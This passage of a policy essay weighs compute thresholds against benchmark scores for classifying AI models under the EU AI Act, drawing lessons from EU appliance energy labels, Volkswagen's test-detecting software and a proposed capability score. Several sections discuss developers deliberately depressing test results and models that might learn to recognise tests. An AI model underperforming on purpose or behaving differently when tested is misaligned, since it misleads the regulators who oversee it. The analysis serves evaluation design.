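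Moonshot compared the model with a similar version it had trained without these restrictions, using an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, which means the released version failed 19% of the tasks, twice the unrestricted version's 9.5%. K3 had scored 33% on the test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

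These three models share a base, so their pre-training compute is about the same, but their hacking scores range from 33% to 90.5%. Additional reinforcement learning raised the score by 57 points, and data filtering lowered it by fewer than 10. Judged by compute alone, the filtered and unfiltered versions would appear equally dangerous. The filter's protection may be temporary, because anyone with the weights could train the model on the missing material using far less compute than Moonshot did.

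Hooker listed data quality among the things that compute doesn't capture, mainly because better data make models stronger. The developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro instead chose its data to weaken one of the model's abilities.

### What compute still predicts

Training compute still matters, even if Hooker's critique is right. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, although they did not assume this relationship when building the scale. Epoch AI also finds that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date.

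Training compute tracks capability most clearly when other things stay equal. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used them to estimate how much more compute should improve benchmark results, then applied the estimate to GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted or better. People found it disappointing because they compared it with smaller models that had gone through reasoning training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* shows a similar pattern for the length of the tasks that models can complete. Within both the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the logarithm of task length rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, at about the same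 slope.

A critic of compute thresholds has also offered support for compute as a guide to capability. Dean Ball, who argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024 that such thresholds were on the way out, commented on Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced the model and was withholding it from general release because of its hacking ability. Bankers and officials were alarmed, but Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, called it "right about on trend" for its size and computing power. He gives no figures, so this is an informed impression, though he had no reason to favour the measure. His comment suggests that a regulator could have used compute to predict a strong model, but not which bank systems it could break into.

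### Large errors in compute, smaller ones in capability

Among models of the same date, training compute can misstate capability by a factor of about ten because of reasoning training, and perhaps thirty because of distillation. Over three years, better methods add a factor of at least eight and possibly a thousand. Multiplying these factors together would double-count, because the yearly estimates already include some of the gains from reasoning training and distillation.

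Capability rises only with the logarithm of compute, so these errors do less damage to a threshold than their size suggests. With the average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score on the scale of Ho and colleagues. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so a tenfold error in compute equals roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. A regulator can tolerate that error when separating the leaders from models several years behind, but it is far too large for ranking the leaders, because the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 of one another.

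Most errors are false negatives, as with Wren, because training compute understates the capability of newer models, distilled models, and any model whose user pays for long reasoning. It overstates the capability of large models that have not had the latest refinement, such as GPT-4.5. For a single dangerous ability, the error can go either way and be much larger, as K3's results on the simulated network suggest.

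Epoch AI points out that revising the threshold every year would correct for the general improvement in methods if that were the only change. But it would not separate two models of the same age and compute, only one of which has had reasoning training, because any compute threshold that covers one also covers the other.

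## Energy labels for household appliances

A regulator can test what a product does instead of relying on a proxy such as compute. The European Union has done this with household appliances since 1994, when it introduced A to G grades for refrigerators. The energy use of refrigerators has since fallen by more than 60%, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU action on Ecodesign and Energy Labelling* (2020). The grades account for only part of this drop, because the EU also bans the least efficient appliances under parallel ecodesign rules. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) attributes about 27% of the combined savings on household bills to labels and the rest to ecodesign.

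An efficiency grade compares the energy an appliance uses with the work it does, so officials have to decide what counts as the work and how laboratories should test it. A court found that officials had chosen the wrong test for vacuum cleaners.

### Watts and dust

Shoppers often judged how well a vacuum cleaner cleaned by its watts, as they had judged a bulb's brightness. The European Commission explains on its page about vacuum cleaners that more input power doesn't always mean better cleaning. In 2013 it responded to this confusion with two regulations.

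The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 666/2013* (2013) required new mains-operated vacuum cleaners to draw less than 1,600 watts from September 2014 and less than 900 watts from September 2017. If the regulation had only limited power, manufacturers could have complied by selling machines that cleaned poorly, so it also set a minimum for dust pick-up, the share of test dust that the machine removes. On carpet, the minimum was 0.70 at first and 0.75 from 2017.

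The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 665/2013* (2013) introduced an energy label for vacuum cleaners. The label showed an energy class, a noise level, and separate A to G grades for cleaning carpets, cleaning hard floors and keeping dust from blowing back into the room. To grade carpet cleaning, a laboratory embeds artificial dust in a strip of Wilton carpet, runs the vacuum cleaner over it at full suction in cycles of five double strokes, and weighs the dust collected inside. For hard floors, it fills a crevice in a wooden plate with dust and weighs the dust removed.

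The energy class also depended on cleaning. For carpet, the formula was:

annual energy in kWh = 17.4 × watt-hours per square metre × 0.8 ÷ (dust pick-up − 0.2)

The 17.4 represents a home of 87 square metres that someone cleans 50 times a year, passing over each spot four times. The last part raises the figure for a machine that leaves dust behind, because its owner would have to keep going over the same spot. The 0.2 adjusts for the difference between the five double strokes in the test and the two the formula assumes at home.

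Two vacuum cleaners that each used 1.2 watt-hours per square metre could earn different grades if one picked up more dust. One with a dust pick-up of 0.90 was rated at 23.9 kWh a year and earned an A, while one with a dust pick-up of 0.72 was rated at 32.1 kWh and earned a B.

### Dyson's challenge

The laboratories tested every vacuum cleaner with an empty bag or bin. Dyson, which makes bagless models, objected that the test did not reflect how people clean their homes. Dust clogs the pores of a bag as it fills, so a test with a new bag could overstate how well bagged machines perform. Both regulations required the Commission to consider within five years whether laboratories could test with a partly full bag or bin instead.

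Dyson asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul an EU regulation on energy labelling. The court rejected the request in 2015 because Dyson had not shown that a more reliable, accurate and reproducible test existed (General Court of the European Union, *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling*, 2015).

In 2017 the higher court, the Court of Justice, ruled that the General Court had misread Dyson's argument. Dyson had argued that the Commission had no power to adopt its test, not only that the test was a poor one, because the directive behind the label required that consumers be told about energy consumption "during use". The case went back to the General Court, which agreed with Dyson in November 2018. *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the Commission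 had to measure performance in conditions as close as possible to actual use, which meant filling the receptacle to some level. The judges could not separate the calculation method from the rest of the regulation, so they annulled the whole regulation.

In 2015 the court considered whether anyone had a better test, and in 2018 whether the existing test measured what the law required. A test can be perfectly repeatable and still not do that. The 2018 judgment also made the Commission's job harder, because a test with dust in the vacuum cleaner has to specify the amount and type of dust, and different laboratories still have to get the same result. The court acknowledged this by requiring the Commission to have regard to scientific validity and accuracy.

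The label disappeared on 18 January 2019, according to Topten, a group that compares efficient products. The power caps remained in force because Dyson had challenged only the label, and they still rely on tests with an empty receptacle. Dyson then sued for compensation for lost sales. The General Court rejected the claim, and Dyson said it would appeal.

In 2015 the Commission froze its work on appliance rules after hostile press coverage and the publicity around Dyson's case. The auditors found that this delayed rules for other products, such as kettles, hand dryers and solar panels, by almost two years.

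No new vacuum cleaner label is in force, and shoppers have now gone without a label for much longer than they had one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2023) is an unnumbered draft that the Commission circulated for discussion but did not adopt. In June 2026 the Commission still listed the label as "in preparation".

### Letters that fill up

A fixed scale becomes less useful as products improve, even when the test is sound. By 2010 so many appliances had reached class A that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above it, which let existing products keep their A. The vacuum cleaner label had the same extension built in from the start, with one scale for 2014 and another for 2017.

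| Annual energy use | Class on the 2014 label | Class on the 2017 label |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kWh | A | A+++ |
| 10 to 16 kWh | A | A++ |
| 16 to 22 kWh | A | A+ |
| 22 to 28 kWh | A | A |
| 28 to 34 kWh | B | B |
| 34 to 40 kWh | C | C |
| 40 to 46 kWh | D | D |
| More than 46 kWh | E, F or G | D |

The better of the two example machines, at 23.9 kWh, would still have been rated A in 2017, but by then A was the fourth class instead of the top one. A buyer who knew the letter but not the scale would not have noticed the drop.

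The extra classes filled up as well. The auditors report that in many product groups most or all models ended up in the top three classes, so buyers could hardly tell good models from bad ones and manufacturers had less reason to improve. The Commission concluded that the plus signs worked less well than plain letters.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) therefore abolished the plus classes and set rules for rescaling labels. When the Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must set the classes so that it expects no product to qualify for class A at first and most models to take at least ten years to reach it. If it expects a technology to develop faster, it must leave both A and B empty.

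The regulation also requires the Commission to review a label's scale if it expects further technical progress and estimates that 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A, or that 50% are in A and B together. It then has 36 months to complete and present a study, with a draft of new rules if needed. If sales don't reach either level within eight years, it must find out what has kept the label from working.

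The first reset labels, for products such as refrigerators, dishwashers and washing machines, appeared in shops in March 2021. Some appliances dropped from A+++ to B or C although the products had not changed. During the four months before a switch, manufacturers supply both labels, and shops then have 14 working days to replace the old ones. The Commission's report cites research in which the reset label made people willing to pay more for top-rated refrigerators than the old label did. Showing both labels together did not have that effect.

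Forecasts of how fast appliances will move up an energy label's scale have been too low for some products and too high for others. Within six years of the rules that reset the scale, 90% of the washing machine models in the EU's product database had reached class A. Televisions and monitors improved more slowly than the Commission expected, and 25% of models are in class G, partly because people want large, sharp screens.

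The trigger also has a practical flaw, because it counts units sold, and manufacturers have to register their models but not report their sales. A database in which 90% of models have an A strongly suggests that washing machines have passed the 30% mark, but the Commission needs other data to confirm it. The Commission took four to five years from the start of the review to publish the labels it revised in 2019. At that pace, a washing machine review that began now would finish around 2030 or 2031.

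For most products, the label also gives the absolute energy consumption, whose meaning doesn't change when the grades are reset. Buyers can use the letter to compare current products and the consumption figure to estimate their electricity bill. An AI label could likewise show both a grade that is reset as the best models improve and a fixed measure for judging danger.

### The test and the home

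Even when manufacturers don't cheat, an appliance can perform much better in the laboratory than at home. The auditors describe a 2017 study by environmental and consumer groups of how laboratories tested dishwashers, televisions and refrigerators. The laboratories ran dishwashers on the Eco programme, which owners use only 18% of the time, played a 2007 video clip on televisions, and tested refrigerators empty with the doors shut.

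The groups changed these conditions for a small sample of products. Dishwashers used 6% to 73% more energy on other programmes, and refrigerators used up to 47% more when someone opened the door every 12 hours. Televisions used between 6% less and 47% more with a different video. Because the changes varied so widely, a realistic test could rank the products differently. A uniform 30% increase would make the labels understate energy use but would not change the ranking.

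Some manufacturers have designed products to detect when they are being tested. In 2010 the Australian consumer group Choice found that two LG refrigerators switched to an energy-saving mode when they detected room conditions like those in a test laboratory. Their star ratings, Australia's equivalent of letter grades, therefore overstated their efficiency in a kitchen. LG agreed to compensate the buyers.

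The Volkswagen case involved a legal limit on pollution rather than a label. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although it met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected tests from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully only during a test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

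Repeating the official test would not have exposed either company, because the refrigerator and the car would have passed again. Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen because they measured the cars outside the test conditions that the software was designed to detect.

Since 2017, EU law has explicitly banned suppliers from selling labelled appliances whose performance automatically changes under test conditions to get a better result. Under the same regulation, if a software update after the sale would worsen any value on the label, the supplier must explain this, get the owner's explicit consent and let the owner refuse without avoidable loss of function.

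The ban on appliances designed to perform differently in tests does not cover the Eco programme, since the owner can choose it at home. The ban also depends on the designer's intent, so a similar rule for AI would miss a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone planning it.

### Who checks the letter

For nearly all appliances, the manufacturer or importer declares the energy class. It tests the product by the official method, prints the result on the label and enters the supporting data in the EU's product database, which now holds about two million models. Only boilers need a certificate from an outside body. The EU publishes the test methods as harmonised standards, and a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to have measured correctly.

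National authorities then check a small number of products, which is called market surveillance. They inspect documents, shops and websites, and occasionally send an appliance to a laboratory. Because even good laboratories never get exactly the same result, the rules for each product set a tolerance, the largest gap allowed between the declared value and the authority's measurement. With a 10% tolerance, for example, an authority would have to accept the A label on a vacuum cleaner declared at 28 kWh even if its own measurement was 30.8 kWh, which is a B.

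Laboratory tests typically cost €1,000 to €10,000 per model, and more for large or complex products. Auditors found that the French authority responsible for labels checked the energy class of fewer than ten products a year in a laboratory, while Sweden's authority tested about 70 products of various types.

The best evidence on wrong declarations comes from a joint project of 24 authorities between 2019 and 2024. The *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024), by PROSAFE, an association of market surveillance authorities, gives the results of 265 laboratory tests. When a product failed, the authority could test three more units of the same model to check whether the first was unrepresentative.

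| Product | Models tested | Failed the first test | Failure confirmed on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 47 | 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Tumble dryers | 30 | 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Water heaters and tanks | 26 | 14 | 6 of 8 |
| Ventilation units | 30 | 17 | 2 of 2 |
| Light sources | 80 | 62 | not reported |
| Local space heaters | 52 | 26 | 1 of 1 |

Of the 265 models, 143 (54%) failed on at least one value, but not all of these had a misleading energy class. All 30 tumble dryers met the efficiency requirements, and their 12 failures concerned other values, such as how damp the laundry was at the end. The Commission puts the share with energy performance outside the tolerance at 43%.

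These rates are a poor guide to the average product, because the authorities looked for suspicious models and sent to the laboratory those that had already failed a check of their documents. The Commission estimated in 2019 that 10% to 25% of products on the market broke the rules, which reduced the expected energy savings by about a tenth. It could not break the estimate down, and the figure also includes faults such as missing labels, so nobody knows what share of declared classes are wrong.

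The retests also suggest that the authorities' own tests can be unreliable. Authorities retested 20 failures and confirmed only 13, and five of the other seven were air conditioners. PROSAFE calls some of the differences between the first test and the retest puzzling. For some of these air conditioners, the official method requires compressor settings that the manufacturer specifies and that the machine doesn't use in a home, so an authority can't run the test without the manufacturer's help. AI evaluators similarly depend on developers when they need to know how to get the best performance from a model.

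EU countries set their own penalties, and the law requires only that they be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In the air conditioner and tumble dryer campaigns, authorities imposed 23 fines totalling €80,600, an average of about €3,500, which is within the price range of a single laboratory test. Losing the right to sell is a bigger threat, and authorities withdrew 29 models in the same campaigns. A Commission proposal from June 2026 would make it easier and faster to act against non-compliant imports (de Briant, 2026, *EU announces plans to make energy labeling more digital, flexible*).

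### Three demands on an output label

Realistic tests should be a legal requirement from the start. Under the 2017 regulation, test standards should now simulate real use as far as possible while remaining a standard method. Tests with dust, food and opening doors take longer and give more variable results, but the drawbacks of unrealistic tests are harder to see. The auditors cite a German study that compared the energy savings the EU had projected for several products with those the study could observe. By one method, the projections were between 2 and 15 times too high. The study's scope may not match the EU's exactly, and cheating and delays also reduce savings, so unrealistic tests explain only part of the gap.

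Regulators also need to plan resets before the first product gets a grade, with a measurable trigger and a deadline for finishing, both of which the EU's old process lacked. The Commission expected a set of rules to take about three and a half years, but the auditors found that it took six for refrigerators and eight for televisions and monitors. By the time the new requirements took effect, the Commission's latest market data were five years old for refrigerators and three for displays. That is slow for appliances and would be too slow for AI models, where a test can go from difficult to saturated in less time than one of these reviews takes.

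Independent checks need money and some freedom to depart from the official test. A study by a group of market surveillance authorities estimated that each euro spent on checking saves €13 in energy. The authorities have an interest in that conclusion, but the checks would still pay for themselves if the true figure were much lower. The official test is needed to rank products fairly and to prove violations, while tests under other conditions can find products that behave differently during the official test, as Volkswagen's diesels did to pass it.

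## The benchmark score proposed for the EU AI Act

The AI Act needs a way to grade the capability of general-purpose AI models, because it defines its systemic-risk class by capability but gives training compute as the only number for judging it. The EU can grade a washing machine by testing the one job it does, but a general-purpose model does thousands, so anyone grading one has to choose which jobs to test and how much each should count.

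Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a second number, a score that combines several benchmark results. Their study is in the same JRC collection as Erben and colleagues' study on counting compute. The European Commission used the collection to prepare its guidelines for providers, but the guidelines still rely on compute to decide who has to notify.

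### Four tests, one number

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled one in for 33 models, from Meta's old Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini, and four benchmarks that developers already use. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions. MATH level 5 has 1,324 competition problems, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

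Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the four columns to one. With only two tests, each model could be plotted as a dot, with its MMLU-Pro result on the horizontal axis and its GPQA result on the vertical. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. PCA finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out. A model's position on that line, its first principal component, replaces the two results with one number and loses little information. The same calculation works for four tests.

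Before extracting the components, the researchers subtracted each test's average from its scores and divided by the typical spread, so that a test with widely scattered results would not dominate. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and they interpret it as general capability. The second accounted for 18% and the third for 6%. A single score based on the first component therefore omits nearly a third of the variation, including differences such as a model being better at programming than its science results would suggest.

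Converted back to ordinary test results, written as fractions of 1, the formula is:

score = 3.27 × GPQA + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The four tests count almost equally once their scores are adjusted for spread. GPQA has the largest weight in the formula because models' scores on it were closer together, so a one-point difference is larger relative to the spread. The weights imply a typical spread of about 15 points for GPQA and 24 for HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 sets the average of the 33 models to zero.

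The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 works out as follows.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3's result | Weight | Result × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.763 | 2.60 | 1.984 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.551 | 3.27 | 1.802 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.662 | 2.30 | 1.523 |
| HumanEval | 0.884 | 1.98 | 1.750 |

The products add up to 7.06, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.81. The study gives 1.83 because it used unrounded weights. One unit on this scale corresponds to about ten percentage points on every test. A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90.

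To turn the score into a threshold, the regulator picks a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, and they say the choice was arbitrary. Nine of the 33 models reach that threshold. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Only two models would have reached a threshold of 2.79, the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1.

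The proposal also includes a simpler version for a wide audience, in which the score is roughly the average of the four test results. GPT-4o averages 63.8%, and the same nine models reach that figure. A regulator that has to defend its decisions in court would probably do better with an average that anyone can check than with a principal component, at least for these four tests.

### Three steps to avoid unnecessary testing

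Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so the proposal lets weak models leave early:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the score.

The percentages are only illustrations. The third step would also include two tests that were left out of the 33-model trial because they were only part of the proposed set. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, and MLE-bench tests whether it can do machine-learning engineering. Both are expensive, so providers would run only a subset of each, which for SWE-bench Verified means 50 of the 500 tasks. As a rough limit, a benchmark should cost at most $1,000 to run and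 take one skilled person at most three days.

The proposal doesn't make clear whether a model has to score below the cut-off on both tests in the second step, or only one, to be exempt from further testing. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA, below the cut-off, and 45.2% on MATH level 5, just above it. It would fall below the final threshold anyway, but a developer would want to know whether it had to pay for the third step.

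### Where the score and compute disagree

The compute label and the score classify several well-known models differently. The training compute estimates are from Epoch AI, except the one for DeepSeek-V3, which is derived from its developer's figures.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Score | Reaches GPT-4o's 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
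| Claude 3 Opus | about 1.6 × 10^25 | Probably | 0.49 | No |
| GPT-4o | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Probably | 0.99 | Sets the line |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Probably not | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| o3-mini | Not published | Probably not | 3.11 | Yes |

The DeepSeek figure is easy to check. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The parameter method counts only the active ones:

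6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about an eleventh of Llama's total. The software developer Simon Willison compared chip time and got the same ratio, with 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.8 million for Llama. Refinement and synthetic data would have had to triple DeepSeek-V3's total to put it over the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B would need only 27% more compute, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

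The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are weaker evidence. Their developers never published the details, so Epoch AI inferred the compute largely from benchmark results. Such an estimate can't be used to test whether compute and benchmark results agree, because it assumes that they do, so only Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen allow a fair comparison. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, nearly double the true figure, which put the model above the threshold when it is actually below.

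DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 19 points on GPQA, though it came out only five months later and used eleven times less training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, five months of progress would explain a factor of about two. The rest of the gap comes from choices that FLOP counts don't measure well, such as the model's data and design.

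The models at the top of the table are an even bigger problem for a compute threshold. Epoch AI thinks that o3-mini, which came first, and o1-mini, which came third, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train because they are small. The Act's definition compares a model with the best available, so the benchmark score seems more likely than the compute threshold to classify all of these models correctly.

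### Models that scored below chance

The score is misleading for some models because the tests didn't work properly on them. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, should have finished near the top, but it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scored −2.66 and came 31st of 33, behind the smallest Llama 2. On MMLU-Pro it got 49.9%, while the testing company Vals AI measured 83.2% (*MMLU Pro*).

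Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this failure. They call the table a proof of concept with many known faults and warn that it may contain others they haven't noticed, and it seems to. Random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, which has four options per question, and about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. R1 got 7.1% on GPQA. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, got 1.5% on GPQA and 2.7% on MMLU-Pro. Scores that low nearly always mean that the software found no answer to mark. The smallest Llama 2's 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview, seems too high. The researchers filled a few missing cells with statistical estimates, and this may be one of them.

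These rows also help to determine the weights, so cleaner data would change the formula a little. The three-step screen is a bigger worry, because with 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, R1 would have been screened out at the first step with no further tests required. The proposed procedure specifies how to prompt the model, how much randomness to allow and how many times to repeat each test, but it doesn't set a token budget, which is what went wrong with R1. A regulator could add a budget and invalidate any result below the guessing rate and any run with many unanswered questions.

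Safeguards on newer models can also affect their scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests that its safeguards flag to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), this happened on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions from benchmarks such as GPQA. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published two sets of results, one with those answers and one without. The Commission ignores safeguards when it classifies a model, so it would want a score for the model without them, which only the developer can easily produce.

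### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes would reorder the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of models. It equals 1 if all pairs keep their order and falls as pairs swap. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a value of 0.97 means about 9 pairs swapped.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 points in every result | 0.97 |
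| Random errors of about 5 points | 0.91 |
| Leaving out one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Leaving out two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Recalculating the weights without 10 of the 33 models | 0.99 |
| Recalculating the weights from only 3 models | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though it calls the analysis preliminary. The analysis shows that the exact weights matter little. But most of the 528 pairs of models are easy to rank, since no plausible error would put Llama 2 above o1-preview, and a regulator cares about the few models close to the threshold. Random errors of 2.5 points in every result would typically move a model's score by about 0.13. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.12 above it, so a shift of that size could change either model's label.

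The line also depends on the reference model's result. GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA in the study, while Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists two versions of it at 50.3% and 53.8%. Using the lower of these would raise the line from 0.99 to about 1.20, above Qwen2.5-72B, although a different test set-up would probably have changed Qwen's result as well. A tolerance like the one for appliances would help, and the Commission could individually assess any model that falls within it.

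### Full marks and leaked answers

The proposal retires a benchmark once it is saturated, which it defines as the three best models all scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. By September 2026 the three best results were 95.5%, 95.2% and 94.7% on GPQA Diamond, and 92.4%, 91.6% and 91.5% on MMLU-Pro. Neither benchmark meets the definition, but Vals AI had stopped running both on new models because it considered them saturated.

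GPQA Diamond shows why the rule triggers too late. The test has 198 questions, and the rule would trigger only when all three leading models got at least 197 right. If two questions have wrong official answers, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 196. The regulator may lower the maximum score to correct for faulty questions, but only after they have been found. The leader and the twelfth-placed model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, are already within five questions of each other.

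That has already happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. Some tests, for example, rejected working programs for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so if none of the 82 could be solved, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The highest score listed in Epoch AI's *GPT-5* is 83%, but under the proposal's rule the benchmark would still appear to have 17 points of room for improvement.

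The same audit found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test material. The tasks come from public software projects that AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 rounds to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

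Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public so that providers can test their own models and know their legal position in advance. But public questions are more likely to end up in training data. They also mention hidden test sets, which would reduce this contamination, but providers would not know their legal position until the regulator had run the tests. A workable compromise would be to publish a benchmark for providers' own estimates and keep a hidden set of similar questions to check them.

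Stanford HAI (2026) finds that even new tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On SWE-Bench Pro, the harder test that OpenAI recommended instead, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Under the proposal, the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions would therefore be updated every six months, much more often than the EU reviews its appliance rules.

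Without updates, a threshold could cover many more models over time. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it ranked first of the 136 models on Epoch AI's general capability index. By late 2026 it ranked 71st of 242. A threshold at GPT-5's level would have covered one model at first and about 70 fifteen months later. Each update would take substantial work, because the regulator would need a new table for the new benchmarks and would have to run them on older models as well. Scores from different editions would not be comparable, so a 2 in one edition might be a 1 in the next.

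### Losing points on purpose

Developers usually use benchmark results as advertising, which keeps the results reasonably accurate. Epoch AI found no significant difference between the GPQA results that developers announced and those it measured itself for the leading models it examined. A legal threshold gives some developers a reason to want a lower result, and a small drop can be enough to put a model below the threshold. Seven more wrong answers on GPQA would have put Qwen2.5-72B just below GPT-4o.

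A developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, or it could run them with poor prompts and tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer several remedies:

- A ban on training with the test questions, in order to raise or lower the result. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose a violation.
- Detailed instructions, which leave less room for a deliberately poor set-up.
- Reputation, since customers may take a low result as a sign of a weak model.
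- Priority for the regulator's result, if the regulator does substantially better with the methods the provider said it had used.

Reputation would deter a company that uses test results to market a model. It is a weaker deterrent for a company that advertises a result from a generous set-up and reports another from the official procedure. The last remedy covers only the methods the provider declared. If a provider declares a low token limit, a regulator that applies the same limit will get the same poor result. Letting the regulator use any reasonable method would be safer.

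Agent tests, in which the model uses tools over many steps, are the easiest to run badly. The proposal requires only a command line, a Python environment and a file-editing tool. These are enough to compare models with one another, which is all the score has to do, but they won't show what a skilled team could get a model to do.

### General ability and particular dangers

A high score means that a model is good at exams and programming. Kimi K3 was within 2.5 points of the best model on GPQA Diamond but far behind the strongest American models in the government hacking tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't claim that their score measures danger. They leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models under the Act, and note that adding programming tests would not help assess biological risk.

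A companion study for the JRC, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), argues that a model can be behind the best models in general capability and still help with a cyberattack. It proposes a "dual trigger", in which regulators look at both general capability and safety benchmarks, which test for particular harmful abilities and tendencies. The EU's Code of Practice names four kinds of risk that providers must always consider: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

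The available tests cover these risks unevenly. Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity quite mature but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. A manipulation test from OpenAI has one AI try to persuade another to hand over money, which may not show much about how well an AI can persuade people.

Some safety benchmarks also measure how well a model resists dangerous requests, which the Commission leaves out of classification. One is AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, on which many models fail more than 10% of the time. Better filtering would improve that result without making the model any less capable. A test of whether the model can do the harmful task with its safeguards off is more useful for classification. The result with safeguards on matters later, when the regulator judges how well the provider has reduced the risk.

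Vanschoren puts the two triggers in sequence to limit cost. Every model would first take cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that reached a minimum score, or that were intended for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis, would go on to the expensive tests for cyberattack and weapons capabilities. This order weakens the second trigger where it matters most, because a specialised model with modest general ability but strong hacking skills could miss the expensive tests unless its developer had declared a sensitive use. Adding a short hacking test and a short biology test to the first round would close much of that gap.

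### Industry's optional route

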